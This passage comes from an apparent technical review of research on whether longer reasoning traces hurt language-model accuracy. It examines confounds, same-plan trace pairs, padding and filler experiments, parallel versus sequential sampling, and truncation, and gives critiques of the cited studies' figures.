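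*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also finds that, for most models, shorter traces are more accurate after controlling for the question. The failed-step fraction, the share of steps in branches the model abandoned, predicted accuracy more consistently than length did. Abandoned branches lengthen a trace and are a sign of trouble, so length could correlate with error even if length itself were harmless. The branches could also cause errors by staying in the context and misleading later steps. The finding suggests that a trace's content matters more than its length, but it doesn't show whether abandoned branches cause errors or are only a sign of a struggling attempt.

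*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each trace with the average length of correct traces for the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model solved only some of the time, partly because accuracy can't vary with length on a question that the model always or never solves. On the partially solved questions, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average and fell as traces got shorter or longer. The paper concludes that controlling length should help most on these questions. However, accuracy would also fall among longer traces if confused attempts ran longer, and in that case shortening them would not improve accuracy.

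Question difficulty seems to be the weaker part of the selection account. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that several models could solve, with little or no explicit reasoning, many of the questions that elicit long traces. Trace length is therefore a poor indicator of question difficulty, though it may still be a good indicator of a confused attempt.

Some studies control for what a question requires but not for the model's confusion. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) analysed 1,080 answers by six models to questions that require facts from several documents. Annotators counted the hops, or moves from one document to another, and compared them with the number the question needed. Correct answers came almost entirely from traces with exactly the required number of hops, and extra hops were associated with errors. But a model that can't find the connecting fact will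 consult more documents and tend to answer wrongly. On HotpotQA, one of the three datasets, extra hops were most common, yet accuracy stayed high.

### Confusion under a fixed budget

The same reasoning supports an objection to the results Gema and colleagues obtained by requesting a reasoning budget. Even when a prompt asks for 4,096 tokens, responses vary in length, and the longest may be the confused ones.

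The objection applies fully to Gema and colleagues' natural samples, but much less to their requested budgets, because each plotted point shows the average accuracy and average length of all responses at one requested budget. Confused responses may be the longest within a budget, but they are averaged with the rest. Unless the request changes how often the model gets confused, every budget has the same share of confused responses and the curve stays flat. If requesting more reasoning makes confusion more frequent, then the request really does lower accuracy, which is the effect at issue. The plots also separate questions by number of distractors. More distractors made traces both longer and less accurate, so pooling the questions would have created a spurious decline.

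The objection does undermine any estimate of the accuracy lost per token. If asking for more reasoning confuses a model more often, and confused traces run long, then the confusion causes part of the extra length. One could use the requested budget as an instrumental variable, dividing the change in accuracy between two budgets by the change in average length. That ratio measures the effect of length only if the request affects accuracy through length alone. This is doubtful here, because the phrases that accompanied the budgets, such as "think harder", could change how a model reasons as well as how much.

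### Pairs of traces that follow the same plan

Another way to deal with confused attempts is to compare only traces that take the same approach. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. They paired responses from the same model that followed the same reasoning plan, where the longer trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. The models included distillations of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs), reasoning models trained independently of those, such as Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss, and models without reasoning training.

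A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged whether two traces shared a plan, with the numbers masked. On grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), a program first checked that both traces performed the same operations with the same dependencies. On MATH-500, the main benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the judge alone decided whether the plans matched. Wang and Reid therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the task on 6,065 pairs. These included every pair in which exactly one trace was correct, since only those pairs can make the average difference nonzero.

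Before pairing, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a correlation of that size would mean accuracy about 7.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of extra length. In same-plan pairs, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared. On MATH-500, the longer traces were half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter ones, pooled across the independently trained reasoning models.

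| Models, on MATH-500 | Difference in points, Qwen judge (95% interval) | Difference in points, Opus judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The longer traces of the DeepSeek-R1 distillations were slightly more accurate. Wang and Reid consider this specific to the released weights, because models that other groups built from the same base and recipe showed no gain. Their description of the results as independent of the judge holds only for the two groups of reasoning models. For the models without reasoning training, the estimate changes sign with the judge, and longer traces were less accurate when Opus was the judge. On GSM8K, longer traces were more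 accurate for some of these models, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B.

Wang and Reid then had a language model label the purpose of the extra text in the longer traces, without telling it which answers were correct. Restating or elaborating a step was about equally common whether the longer trace won or lost. In the DeepSeek distillations, checking a step and testing an answer by substitution were both more common when the longer trace won. The result for checking a step also held in the independently trained models.

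### What the matching removes

The pairs hold both the question and the plan constant, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the correlation vanishing. The correlations within single problems in *Re²* suggest that fixing the question alone would not have been enough to remove it.

Fixing the plan also removes part of the effect that the search explanation predicts. Suppose a model starts with a sound approach, begins to doubt it and switches to a bad one. Its trace no longer follows the same plan as a short trace that kept to the sound approach, so a judge should not pair the two. If long deliberation does its damage mainly through such switches, same-plan pairs will show no loss, however large the damage is. In causal terms, the plan lies on the path from longer deliberation to error, and holding it constant blocks that path. The null result is therefore weak evidence on whether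 search does harm.

The judges may also screen out some other mistakes. When only one of two traces is correct, the traces must differ somewhere, and if the difference is a wrong operation, a judge checking for equivalent reasoning could reject the pair. The remaining pairs would then agree in correctness more often than random pairs of attempts, which would pull the average difference towards zero.

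The evidence on context length is more direct. If a longer context alone lowered accuracy appreciably, the longer traces should have lost noticeably more often than they won, and in the reasoning models they did not. But Wang and Reid give only the ratio of the lengths. A ratio of 1.5 could mean 3,000 tokens against 2,000 or 30,000 against 20,000, so the result does not extend to the longest traces. Extra checking might also have raised accuracy by as much as the longer context lowered it. The labels give some reason to doubt that, because restatement, which adds little besides length, was not noticeably more common when the longer trace lost.

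### Rewritten traces and length-matched filler

A length-matched baseline keeps the number of tokens the same and changes what they contain. Wang and Reid approached this by taking a model's own trace and having either that model or Qwen3-32B write concise and verbose versions of it. Two validators, an algorithmic one based on the graph of computations and a language-model judge, checked whether the reasoning had stayed the same. They then gave the target model the question and a rewritten trace with the numbers masked, and had it complete the phrase "The answer is".

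The verbose version scored higher in 25 of the 32 combinations of four target models and eight benchmarks, according to at least one validator. The gain was typically 1 to 4 points under the language-model judge. The validators erred in opposite directions, with the algorithmic one rejecting more of the verbose rewrites and the language model accepting more of them. The largest exception was on a coin-flip task, where Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 21 points lower with the verbose version.

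When Wang and Reid masked numbers more aggressively, the verbose version's advantage grew by a median factor of 3.24 on four arithmetic benchmarks. This masking reduces a terse line such as "6 + 8 = 14" to its operators, while the verbose version still describes someone who had some toys and bought more. The two versions differ greatly in content, so length does not explain the larger gap.

The filler condition comes from a separate experiment on GSM8K, in which Qwen3-32B rewrote reference solutions at four levels of detail, averaging from 19 to 285 words. Wang and Reid padded the 19-word version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. They meant it to match the longest version, but it ran to about 119 words, closer to the second-longest version's 139.

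Across six models, the padded version scored between 2.5 points below and 4.9 points above the concise one. The 139-word version beat the padded version on every model, by 2 to 25 points, so the additional reasoning produced most of the gain. The comparison between the padded and concise versions is more relevant to context length. It shows no large harm, but two of the six models had small, statistically significant losses. The padding added only about a hundred words, which is very little compared with a 16,000-token trace.

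### Several short attempts against one long chain

Parallel sampling provides a baseline matched on total tokens. A model makes four independent attempts of 4,000 tokens each instead of writing one chain of 16,000 tokens, so no attempt has more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning in its context. Because the experimenter chooses the split, attempts can't end up in the long condition because the model was confused.

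If the four short attempts do better, the shorter context may still not be the reason. Researchers usually combine parallel attempts by majority vote, which helps on its own. With two possible answers and independent attempts that are each right 60% of the time, a vote among five is right 68% of the time, although no single attempt has improved. Separate attempts also explore more varied approaches, and a mistake in one can't carry over to another. To isolate the benefit of voting, an experimenter can apply the same vote to the successive answers in a long chain, or compare a single short attempt with the chain.

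*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested voting, context length and exploration separately. In the sequential condition, a model answered the same question up to eight times with its earlier solutions in context. Parallel attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming. Majority voting over the sequential answers did not improve results in mathematics. In programming, using tests to select the best solution in the chain narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of this improvement came from recovering correct solutions that later attempts had spoiled.

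Context length didn't account for the gap either. When Gu and colleagues showed the model only its latest solution, making its input about as short as in the parallel condition, it still did worse. They also added up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt, which left the accuracy of single attempts unchanged. They attribute most of the gap to reduced exploration. When models could see earlier solutions, they reasoned much less and tended to repeat themselves, sometimes word for word.

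Gu and colleagues, however, matched the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens, and the sequential models wrote far fewer reasoning tokens per solution. Studies that match tokens have found the opposite. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), sequential refinement by a Qwen3 model beat parallel attempts with majority voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points on GPQA Diamond, at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The smallest budgets may have left too few tokens for each parallel attempt. That is less of a concern in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), where a single attempt at a competitive programming problem took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34% of the time. At 160,000 tokens, refinement reached about 49% and parallel attempts about 45%. Refinement alone levelled off at about 55%, while a combination of the two methods reached 61% with 7.6 million tokens.

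*Does Thinking More always Help?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that extended thinking is a poor use of the budget because it mainly makes a model's outputs more variable. But its long condition forced the model to continue by inserting "Wait", which is a different kind of search from refining a complete solution. Forced continuation can therefore do worse than parallel sampling even though refinement does better.

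Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, worked at a much larger scale, with a budget of 1.6 million output tokens per problem. They divided it into eight blocks of 200,000 and spent the blocks on one, two, four or eight independent attempts. Let $q$ be the probability that a fresh attempt solves a problem in one block. If every further block of a long attempt is worth as much as a fresh start, the probability of success after $K$ blocks is

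$$s(K)=1-(1-q)^K$$

How the budget is split among $N$ attempts of $K$ blocks then makes no difference, because the probability that all of them fail is $(1-q)^{NK}$, which depends only on the total number of blocks. If accuracy is lower than this formula predicts, continuing an attempt is worth less than starting over, as would happen with a harmful context or a stuck search. Higher accuracy than predicted means that earlier work is useful.

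Earlier work is useful when a model has found a strategy but needs more time to carry it out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per block of finding a strategy. Once it finds one, it has a 50% chance of completing the proof within that block and an 80% chance of completing it by the end of the next. A one-block attempt then succeeds 5% of the time, and at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 9.75% of the time. A single two-block attempt succeeds with probability $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.1\times0.5$, or 12.5%.

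Hasan and colleagues tested four models on 57 Olympiad-level problems, three times each. They counted a run as successful if any attempt produced a valid proof, so voting played no part. For a single long attempt, the reference formula predicted the number of solved runs out of 171 with a typical error of 2.4 for GPT-5.5 and 4.0 for GPT-5.4. When given a short sketch of the right strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block, so extra time for execution could help little. The formula fitted Claude Opus 4.8 less well, with an error of 7.2, which fell to 2.9 after including the model's measured gains from longer execution.

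For the GPT models, then, continuing a long session for another 200,000 tokens worked about as well as starting afresh. This is hard to reconcile with a large penalty for length. But Hasan and colleagues counted all the tokens a model wrote during a session of repeated critique and revision, and the context may not have held all of them at once. They also modelled the chance that a model had solved a problem by a given block, which by definition never falls as the session continues.

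Recent evaluations often limit the context of long attempts by design. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared single long attempts with several shorter parallel ones under the same total budget. Parallel attempts helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions answered without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where a model builds on the state of its working environment. In the long attempts, a summary replaced earlier turns whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, so even with a budget of 30 million tokens, the context stayed at a small fraction of that length.

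## Padding: a longer context without more deliberation

Splitting a budget into long and short attempts changes both the content and the length of the context. An experimenter who pads a context tries to change only its length, so that extra deliberation can't explain any fall in accuracy.

### Padding in the prompt

The largest accuracy losses occur in older models, on prompts where Du and colleagues put filler between a problem's evidence and its question. In their simplest task, Variable Summation, the evidence is a list of 50 variables with their values, and the question asks for the sum of three of them. The other tasks are GSM8K arithmetic problems (with worked steps in the evidence), multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and short programming problems from HumanEval.

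A model that can't find the evidence will fail however well it reasons, so Du and colleagues tested retrieval separately. They asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63% to 39% with the essays. Mistral 7B recited the HumanEval problems more reliably with the essays than without them, but its accuracy on them fell from 35% to zero.

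Retrieval was imperfect in other cases. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama's recitation score on Variable Summation fell by 17 points, and Mistral's on MMLU fell by 29, more than its accuracy did. The recitation test also shows only that a model can copy a block of text when told to. To add three variables, the model must pick three values out of fifty while solving the problem, and it could fail at this even if it can copy the text correctly.

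Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with spaces and, in a further test, masked the filler, still leaving 30,000 tokens between the evidence and the question. They also put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
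|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Variable Summation | 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |
| Mistral, Variable Summation | 68% | −66 | −28 | −34 | −17 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 71% | −34 | −30 | −15 | −8 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | −20 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35% | −35 | −11 | −8 | −10 |

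Every entry is a loss, but the sizes are imprecise. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's accuracy on unpadded GSM8K problems was 70.6% in one experiment and 64.2% in another, so differences of a few points between columns aren't reliable. Mistral's advertised context window is also only 32,000 tokens, so these prompts nearly filled it.

The MMLU results best separate the effect of context length from that of deliberation. The prompt limited the answer to the number of the correct option, so the models had no written reasoning that padding could disrupt. Llama lost about 20 points whether the filler was essays, spaces or masked tokens, and whether or not it separated the evidence from the question.

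Some of the accuracy loss appeared at the lengths of ordinary reasoning traces. With 3,750 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 11 points on MMLU and 2 on GSM8K. With 15,000, close to the longest traces that Gema and colleagues allowed, it fell by 16 points on MMLU and 4 on GSM8K.

### Closed models and the recitation repair

Du and colleagues also padded prompts for commercial models with up to 30,000 spaces, and these models lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both stayed at 100% on Variable Summation. GPT-4o lost at most 2 points on MMLU and 7 to 9 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on GSM8K, depending on the length of the padding.

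The results for Claude are unreliable. Du and colleagues call the model Claude 3.5 in their table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text. Its rows for Variable Summation and HumanEval are also identical, with an accuracy of 90.2% and losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. These numbers fit HumanEval, which has 164 problems, because 148 correct answers make 90.2% and one more error lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. All the other Variable Summation scores in the paper are whole percentages, so the Variable Summation row is probably a copying mistake.

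Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell by 68 points to about 15%, well below the 25% that random guessing among four options would give. A model that had only become worse at using the evidence should not do worse than guessing. Refusals or answers in the wrong format are a likelier cause, and Du and colleagues mention that closed models sometimes refused to recite evidence from a long input.

They also tested a fix in which the model first recites the relevant evidence from the long prompt, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Not all of the gain came from shortening the context, because the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. Even so, the essays lowered Mistral's accuracy by only about 10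 points with the fix, compared with 35 without it. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions that require finding the answer in a set of documents.

This evidence underlies the conjecture that long chains of thought hurt accuracy by lengthening the context. It makes the conjecture plausible for Llama and Mistral, though neither is a reasoning model. Du and colleagues link the losses to a positional bias that models acquire in training. Such a bias would depend on how developers train a model, so later models may not have it to the same degree.

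### Long-context performance in 2026

Current models handle long inputs far better than earlier ones, but their accuracy still falls as inputs grow towards a million tokens. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as retrieval, multi-step reasoning and code understanding, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' overall scores were on average 24.3% lower for lengths up to a million tokens than for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning had the largest, 60.5%.

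The losses depended on the task. When the range of context lengths extended to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in the prompt, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. Its score also fell from 75 to 31 on a question-answering task that Huang and colleagues lengthened by padding. Many models declined less on code understanding.

We can infer little from these scores about reasoning traces of 16,000 tokens. Each score is an average over all the lengths in its range, weighted by the intervals between test lengths. Because the test lengths double at each step, the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens gets about half the weight in the million-token score, while the interval from 8,000 to 16,000 gets only 7% of the weight in the 128,000-token score. Huang and colleagues also cut the middle out of inputs that exceeded a model's window, so part of the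 average loss comes from models that never received the whole input.

*GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over graphs within long inputs, found no clear decline in two models' scores at very long context lengths. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. That difference was not statistically significant, but a test that cannot distinguish an 11-point fall from chance is too small to rule out a moderate loss. The type of filler had no clear effect either, although Gemini did somewhat better with essays (88%) than with code (72%).

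At lengths that models handle well, difficulty seems to matter more than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept most of its inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the easy versions, but accuracy collapsed on the hard ones. In the main test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, length and difficulty rose together. GPT-5.5 remained accurate on proofs up to 16 steps deep and declined at 20 to 22, while Claude Opus 4.7 dropped sharply between 14 and 16 steps and was close to chance at 22.

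None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of lengthening the context from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens on a problem that needs sustained reasoning. The closest evidence comes from experiments that put padding in front of hard mathematics problems. Gu and colleagues found no loss in accuracy after adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code, but *Reasoning Shift* found a loss after adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

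### Padding shortens the reasoning that follows

*Reasoning Shift* placed the Shakespeare before each of 400 Olympiad-level problems, labelled it as old data, and gave the models a reasoning budget of 80,000 tokens. All five models became less accurate, by 2.5 points (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to 9.8 points (gpt-oss-120b). Their reasoning traces also became shorter. The average fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 28,771 to 16,415 for Qwen3.5-27B.

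The content of the padding made almost no difference. Replacing Shakespeare with lemmas and proofs from Olympiad mathematics changed accuracy by no more than half a point for the two models tested, and the traces were slightly shorter still. The plays did not seem to confuse the models. Qwen3-32B mentioned them briefly, if at all.

Padding mainly shortened the checking that the model did after reaching its first candidate answer. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached that answer after 797 tokens without padding and 698 with it, but its whole trace shrank from 3,421 tokens to 2,375. To test whether the padding itself made the model stop, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones. Without padding, 21% of the traces ended within those tokens. With 16,000 tokens of padding, 46% did, even though the preceding trace was the same.

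Padding a prompt therefore lowers accuracy in two ways, by lengthening the context and by reducing how much the model deliberates. The second effect is absent from the MMLU results for Llama and Mistral, because those models wrote no reasoning. For reasoning models, the two effects need separate estimates.

One way to estimate how much of the loss comes from shorter deliberation is to restore the deliberation and measure the remaining loss. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, on examples that included irrelevant text. Before this training, padding the prompt with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the model's reasoning traces from 2,671 tokens to 1,908 and lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.5% to 91.4%. After the training, its traces were nearly as long with the padding as without it (2,806 tokens against 2,869), but the padding still lowered accuracy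 from 96.1% to 93.8%. Restoring the length reduced the loss from 3.1 points to 2.3.

With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation instead of Shakespeare, the loss was slightly larger after the training (6.3 points) than before (5.4 points). These differences are only a few problems out of 500. They suggest that shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the loss, although the training may have taught the model to write more text without checking its work any better.

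Another estimate comes from the experiment in which models rechecked the traces they had written under the padding. For Gemma 4 31B, the extra checking raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the padding in place and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% the model scored without any padding. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 68.5% with the padding in place and to 69.3% with it removed, well short of its unpadded 74.5%. Much of the damage to its traces apparently remained after the padding was removed.

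The researchers also ran 30 of the Olympiad problems 50 times each with and without the Shakespeare padding, and found that the loss of accuracy was concentrated on the medium and hard problems.

### Filler in place of reasoning

Padding a reasoning trace resembles a long chain of thought more closely than padding the prompt does, because the extra text sits where the model's own working would be instead of before the reasoning starts.

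In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic ran an early version of this test to find out whether a chain of thought helps because of what it states or because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with a string of ellipses, which ranged from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought sampled for the same question.

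The ellipses did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, while real reasoning raised it from 28% to 43% on algebra problems. Accuracy dropped slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA as the filler grew. Lanham and colleagues suggest that such strings may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the drop would be due to the strange text and not its length. The filler was also short by current standards, because the chains of thought it replaced averaged four sentences. Wang and Reid's later test used similarly short filler, about a hundred words, which did not reduce accuracy by much.

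### Irrelevant text inserted into a trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, left most of the reasoning in place and disturbed a single step. They used nine open-weight reasoning models and problems that every model had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered the last remaining step, and let the model continue eight times. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

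Three of the alterations inserted material unrelated to the problem. One replaced the step with a Wikipedia paragraph, another scattered random characters through it until they made up a third of the text, and the third replaced it with the start of a chain of thought on a different topic. (The other alterations were rewordings, correct continuations and errors.) Most models recovered from the unrelated material almost every time. They typically identified the text as out of place, wrote something like "Wait", and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences.

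These insertions test distraction more than context length, because each was only about one reasoning step long. Early insertions did more damage than late ones, although a paragraph adds the same number of tokens wherever it goes. A model interrupted early has less of its own work to return to, and this fits the pattern better than context length does.

The models needed much more reasoning to recover. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, QwQ-32B's traces were 167% longer than the originals, not counting the inserted text, and those of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, were 665% longer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces about five times as long after even one correct step from another model, so it may start over whenever its reasoning contains something it did not write.

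Irrelevant text thus shortened the trace when placed in the prompt and lengthened it when placed inside the trace. Both experiments therefore changed the amount of deliberation along with the length of the context.

The longer traces are some evidence that a longer context alone does not greatly reduce accuracy. If it did, these models should have failed often after their reasoning more than doubled in length, and QwQ-32B mostly did not. But von Recum and colleagues had selected problems that all nine models could solve, including the smallest, so a moderate effect on hard problems would not show up.

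Recovery was also less complete than the averages suggest. On the logic problems, when an unrelated chain of thought began a tenth of the way in, adding the word "Wait" right after it raised the share of solved problems by 20.5 percentage points, averaged across models. At least that share must have gone unsolved without the prompt to reconsider. The models could solve these problems, but a few irrelevant sentences were enough to make them fail.

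### Several problems in one context

A trace can also grow long with reasoning unrelated to the question. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, told them to solve them all, and scored only the last. When a model reached the last problem, its context already held its solutions to the earlier ones. The last problem was no harder than it would have been alone, and none of the earlier work helped with it.

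All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems preceded it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less accuracy, but Golikov and colleagues tested them only on single problems and sequences of four because of the cost. They call the effect intra-query attention dilution and attribute it to the standard attention mechanism, which has no way to close off finished work.

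To support this, they measured where three of the open-weight models directed their attention while solving the fourth problem in a sequence. For each generated token $t$, they added up the attention weights $A_{t,j}$ on all tokens $j$ in a region $R$ of the context:

$$\mu_R(t)=\sum_{j\in R}A_{t,j}$$

They then averaged over tokens and attention heads in each layer. In the middle and late layers, the earlier problems and their solutions received between 10% and 16.5% of the attention. The system prompt and instructions received up to 32.9%. This fits a common pattern in language models, where attention heads put spare weight on the opening tokens.

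If all four solutions were equally long, the earlier three would make up an average of 86% of the text while the model wrote the fourth. Evenly spread attention would give them about that share, so 10% to 16.5% would mean that the earlier problems received far less attention than their length predicts. That attention could still have caused errors, but Golikov and colleagues did not test this by changing the attention and checking whether accuracy recovered.

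### Other explanations for the decline across problems

Part of the decline could come from the token limit. Golikov and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens for the whole response and scored any response that reached the limit as wrong. A model that has to solve three problems first has fewer tokens left for the fourth. If the share of cut-off responses rose from 2% to 12%, accuracy could fall by up to 10 points without any change in how well the model reasons. Golikov and colleagues report the share of cut-off responses at both ends of each curve, but they still count those responses as failures when calculating accuracy.

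The models may also have put less effort into each problem because the prompt contained several. The test doesn't control for this, but *Reasoning Shift* does in a similar experiment. It put two Olympiad-level problems in one prompt and scored both answers. Each problem appeared once first and once second, so the problems in both positions were equally difficult.

| Model | Alone | First of two | Second of two | After 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | After another problem in an earlier turn |
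|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 66.8% | 58.0% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 68.0% | 62.0% | 70.8% | 72.8% |

Accuracy dropped even on the first problem, before the model had written a solution to any other. Gemini's accuracy fell by 14.5 points on the first problem and 17 on the second, while gpt-oss-120b did no worse on the second than on the first. Merely having another problem in the prompt evidently lowers accuracy, perhaps because models divide their effort. The models wrote between 28% and 41% fewer reasoning tokens per problem than when they solved one at a time.

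When a problem came second rather than first, accuracy fell by a further 9 points for Qwen and 6 points for Kimi. This is the part of the drop that could come from earlier reasoning in the context, and a test that scores only the last problem can't separate it from the effect of being given several problems at once. On programming problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 51% on the first task and 86% on the second, a difference that accumulated context can't explain.

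Golikov and colleagues also had no condition with neutral text of the same length. The Shakespeare condition is a rough substitute. It added 64,000 tokens, far more than a solution to one extra problem, yet Qwen, Gemini and Kimi were more accurate after it than on the second of two problems. Gpt-oss-120b did equally badly in both conditions. The number of tokens is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy these models lose. The content of the tokens, or the task in the prompt, seems to matter more.

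The last column of the table supports this reading. All four models did better on the scored problem when the other problem came in an earlier turn than when it came first in the same prompt. However, many chat systems drop a model's reasoning from earlier turns and keep only its answer. If that happened here, the context in this condition was also much shorter.

### How filler differs from a real trace

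Even a perfectly controlled padding experiment measures only the effect of filler. A real reasoning trace differs from filler in ways that could make the effect of its length larger or smaller.

Filler may give a model extra computation, which it might use to work on the problem without writing anything down. Padding would then both help and harm, and the experiment would measure only the net effect. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit in 2023, but they tested only one model, which had not been trained to use filler. Gemini 2.0's gains on padded arithmetic problems could come from this extra computation, or from a problem with the unpadded run, since all three gains are measured against that one baseline.

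Unusual filler can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. A prompt with 25,000 consecutive spaces is unlike anything a model sees in ordinary use. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model's response to such a prompt correctly restated that $x_2$ was 100 and that $x_3$ was $x_2+46$, but then stated that $x_3$ could not be computed because $x_2$ was unknown. Shakespeare is more natural than spaces, but it is still unusual text to put before an Olympiad problem. The fine-tuning of Olmo 3 was partly a test of whether unfamiliar filler causes the drop in accuracy. Training on similar padding restored the length of the traces but not all of the accuracy, so unfamiliarity is probably only part of the explanation.

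On the other hand, neutral filler may distract a model less than its own reasoning does. A long trace is full of numbers from the same problem, half-finished derivations and rejected answers, any of which the model could use by mistake. Filler such as Shakespeare or unrelated lemmas contains no wrong answers to the question. Padding with neutral text can therefore underestimate the harm a real trace causes, though the additional harm would come from the trace's content, not its length.

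The position of the filler also matters. When filler separated the evidence from the question, the only copy of the evidence was tens of thousands of tokens away. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced Llama's loss on Variable Summation from 48 points to 20. A reasoning model often copies the quantities it is using into its latest steps, so the relevant numbers may be nearby even when the original question is not. If so, the 20-point loss is the better guide to how much length alone lowers a reasoning model's accuracy, although Llama was not trained to reason at length.

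To separate these factors, an experiment has to vary the content and the position of the filler independently. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) does this for prompts. Its filler is solved arithmetic problems, the same problems without solutions, or unrelated prose, at lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. An equivalent test for reasoning traces would insert several thousand tokens of each kind at a fixed point in a partial solution to a hard problem, then check how much more the model writes and whether its answer is right.

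## Truncation: asking for the answer partway through the trace

Unlike padding, truncation removes tokens from the context. Cutting a finished trace at many points and asking for the answer at each one shows where the model could first have answered correctly and whether its answer later became wrong.

The model writes a complete trace, which the experimenter splits into steps, usually at line breaks or after a set number of tokens. At each cut, the experimenter keeps the earlier text unchanged and inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, often followed by a phrase such as "the final answer is". The model then completes the answer. Sampling several answers at one cut gives an estimate of accuracy there, and repeating this at every cut gives a curve of accuracy against position.

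*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut traces averaging 2,391 tokens at only three points. Keeping the first three-quarters of the trace preserved over 90% of the originally correct solutions, keeping the first half preserved about three-quarters, and keeping the first quarter preserved nearly half. Some wrong answers also became right.

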